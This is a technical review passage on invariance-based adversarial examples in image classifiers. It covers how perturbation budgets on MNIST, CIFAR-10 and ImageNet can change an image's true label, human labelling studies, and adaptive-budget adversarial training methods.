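Robust accuracy may not reveal the problem. If the dataset contains only squares at 0.3 and 0.9, a classifier that switches from "dark" to "light" at 0.6 has 100% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25, but it still mislabels every square from 0.5 to 0.6 as dark. MNIST has similar gaps, because its digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues note that networks can also learn features that are too robust. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even under strong noise, but a digit can have that many bright pixels without being an 8.

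A budget should therefore be smaller than the distance from each picture to the nearest picture of another class, including pictures outside the dataset. This is harder to ensure under a looser threat model. Allowing rotations, recolouring or a larger LPIPS distance enlarges the set of pictures that the classifier must label the same way, and one of them may belong to another class. For example, recolouring can turn a red traffic light green. This problem is separate from the trade-off between perturbation types, which can occur even when every true label stays the same.

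A better distance measure can't easily solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as classification. With such a distance, one could classify pictures by storing a single example of each class and giving every new picture the label of the nearest example.

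### Changing digits within the budget

To test real classifiers, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits until people saw a different digit. Their algorithm takes a test digit and searches the training set for the closest digit of another class, after trying small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. In the L∞ version, it then blends the test digit towards that match as far as the budget allows. With a budget of 0.4, a black pixel can brighten from 0 to 0.4 and a white one can fade from 1 to 0.6.

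The L0 version, which limits the number of changed pixels, groups the differences between the two digits into clusters and tries applying only some of the clusters. Erasing part of the left side of an 8, for instance, may be enough to turn it into a 3. A generative network selects the most convincing result. Successful edits changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label:

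| Limit | Algorithm | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | – |
| L∞ = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They tested these digits on a network with a certified defence, which guaranteed 87% accuracy on the test set for any L∞ change up to 0.4. The network's answers matched people's labels for 12% of the hand-made examples and 60% or 63% of the automated ones (the paper gives both figures). The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the network keeps the original label, even when that label is no longer right.

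The gap between 60% and 12% agreement mostly reflects how often the edits changed people's labels. They did so for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a network that never changed its answer would agree with people on about 63% and 12%, respectively.

### More robust networks agree less with people

A fairer comparison uses only the pictures whose label changed. The table compares standard robust accuracy, which treats the original label as correct, with how often the classifier agrees with people on the automatically generated L∞ examples that succeeded. Binary-ABS is a defence that first turns every pixel black or white.

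| Network | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| L2 training | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |
| L∞ training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |

Binary-ABS can cause this because it thresholds pixel brightness. If an attacker draws a faint 4 over a 1, using strokes of brightness 0.4, the defence turns the new strokes back to black and the network receives only the 1. Networks trained against L∞ noise on MNIST often learn a similar threshold.

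Only 21 automated examples succeeded at 0.3, so each one accounts for nearly five percentage points. Adversarial training is not the sole cause of excessive invariance, because even the undefended network agreed with people on only a third of these examples.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the budget rose. A network trained at 0.2 was only 6% accurate under ordinary noise attacks at 0.3, but it agreed with people less than an undefended network did on label-changing edits of that size. The networks were thus excessively invariant even to changes too large for their training to protect against. The argument about norm balls does not explain errors outside the ball, so the features the networks learn probably matter too.

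Rotating and shifting the training pictures before adding noise increased the networks' agreement with people. But at large budgets, the networks still did worse than an undefended one.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same trade-off and tried to train it away. They used 500 automated examples, relabelled by ten people, and tested on hand-made ones:

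| Training | Unaltered digits | L∞ noise of 0.3 | Label-changing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Noise | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Noise, then relabelled edits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both together gave the best balance but did not match the best result in either of the last two columns. The new labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues trained the ordinary network on the edited digits with the original labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

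### Does this happen with photographs?

The MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten to thirteen times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could resist such large changes. For ImageNet, they give examples instead of a test. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an L2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size was invisible. Small objects occupy few pixels, so an attacker can replace them with a small L2 change.

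Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how little a photograph must change for people to see another class. They altered photographs using a network trained against L2 noise of 3, then showed each picture for a fifth of a second and asked people to choose among nine kinds of animal. With an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer named the original class. When the changes targeted a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A network that gave the same answer for every image within that distance of a photograph would therefore disagree with people about some images near most photographs. But 30 is ten times the budget used to train the network, so the result is more a warning about future defences than evidence against current ones.

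Label changes also occur at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, three team members and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that fooled a very robust network, and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of those 727, most of the people chose the same label as the network. The network's answer changed along with the picture, so these are not invariance-based examples. The benchmark still counts them as errors, so a network scores better by ignoring the change. Without the 727 pictures, the network's accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

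Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, searched ImageNet without a norm limit. For example, their method moves a picture of a goose towards a picture of a dog while keeping the classifier's confidence in "goose" high. At each step, it removes the part of the movement along the loss gradient. If the dog picture lies in the direction (3, 4) and the gradient points along the second axis, the method moves along (3, 0). It then makes a small correction to restore any lost confidence.

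For both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the search ended at pictures that looked like the dog but that the network still classified as a goose. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the final pictures were on average only about 12/255 from the target in L∞. As modifications of the dog picture, they are much like ordinary sensitivity-based examples. However, the network also remained confident in "goose" along the whole straight line from the goose to the final picture, and standard attacks don't produce such a path.

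Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to real changes, but their results are mixed. They measured average confidence in the original class over triangles between a source picture and two of the final pictures. Adversarial training raised this confidence from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for a vision transformer. No people labelled the final pictures, but those for adversarially trained networks were further from their targets, and some kept visible traces of the source.

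The 2026 paper *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* studies a related trade-off between telling classes apart and resisting attack. It compares two kinds of final layer, one of which measures the distance from a picture's features to a reference point for each class. If the features are 5 units from one of these points and move by 0.5 units, that distance changes by at most 10%. This concerns small changes to features, not pictures whose true label has changed.

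### Budgets set for each picture

Some training pictures are closer to another class than other pictures are, so a defence could give each picture its own budget. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) raise a picture's budget if the network still labels it correctly under an attack slightly stronger than the current budget allows. If the network fails that test but labels the picture correctly under an attack at the current budget, they keep the budget unchanged. If it fails both tests, they lower the budget.

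On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83.2% to 87.3%, while accuracy under PGD at 8/255 fell only from 42.4% to 41.2%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 gained 12 points on unaltered pictures but lost 13 under attacks with a large budget of 16/255.

The rule sets budgets based on the network's mistakes instead of human labels, so a picture gets a small budget whenever the network is easy to fool near it, even if no picture of another class is nearby. Balaji and colleagues observed that many of the pictures with small budgets looked ambiguous, but they did not test invariance-based examples.

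Later methods choose budgets in other ways, but none of them checks whether the true label changes within the budget. *CAT* (2020) starts each picture's budget at zero and increases it during training, up to a maximum. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) bases the budget on how vulnerable the unaltered picture is, measured by its loss. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) gives half the pictures the full budget and the other half none, which saves computation.

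Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, address label changes more directly. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, an attacked picture of a frog may look partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training still trains the network to label it "frog". Training at that budget instead of 8/255 lowered one network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 81% to 65%. They also noticed that labels change at smaller perturbations in low-contrast pictures.

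Once the attacks become large, their method alternates between two kinds of training step. In one, an LPIPS penalty keeps the attacked picture looking like the original, and the network learns to give both the same answer. In the other, the attack has no such penalty, and the network learns to match a mixture of two predictions:

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ̂)

Here f gives class probabilities and δ̂ is an attack of the same size or larger. If α = 0.8 and f gives probability 1 to "frog" for the original picture and to "deer" for the attacked one, the target is 80% frog and 20% deer.

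With a large network, Addepalli and colleagues' method reached 58.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier method they tested. Under two attacks at 16/255 that tend to preserve the label, accuracy rose from 30.9% to 35.3%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed at about 85%. However, the method uses the network's own prediction in place of a human label, and they did not measure how often the network agreed with people on pictures whose label had changed.

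They also assume that no change within 8/255 alters the true label, which conflicts with the 727 pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues rejected. The conflict may come from differences in the networks being attacked. An attack on a weak network can succeed with meaningless noise, but an attack on a very robust network more often has to change what the picture shows. If so, a limit that was safe for testing older defences may be too large for testing better ones.
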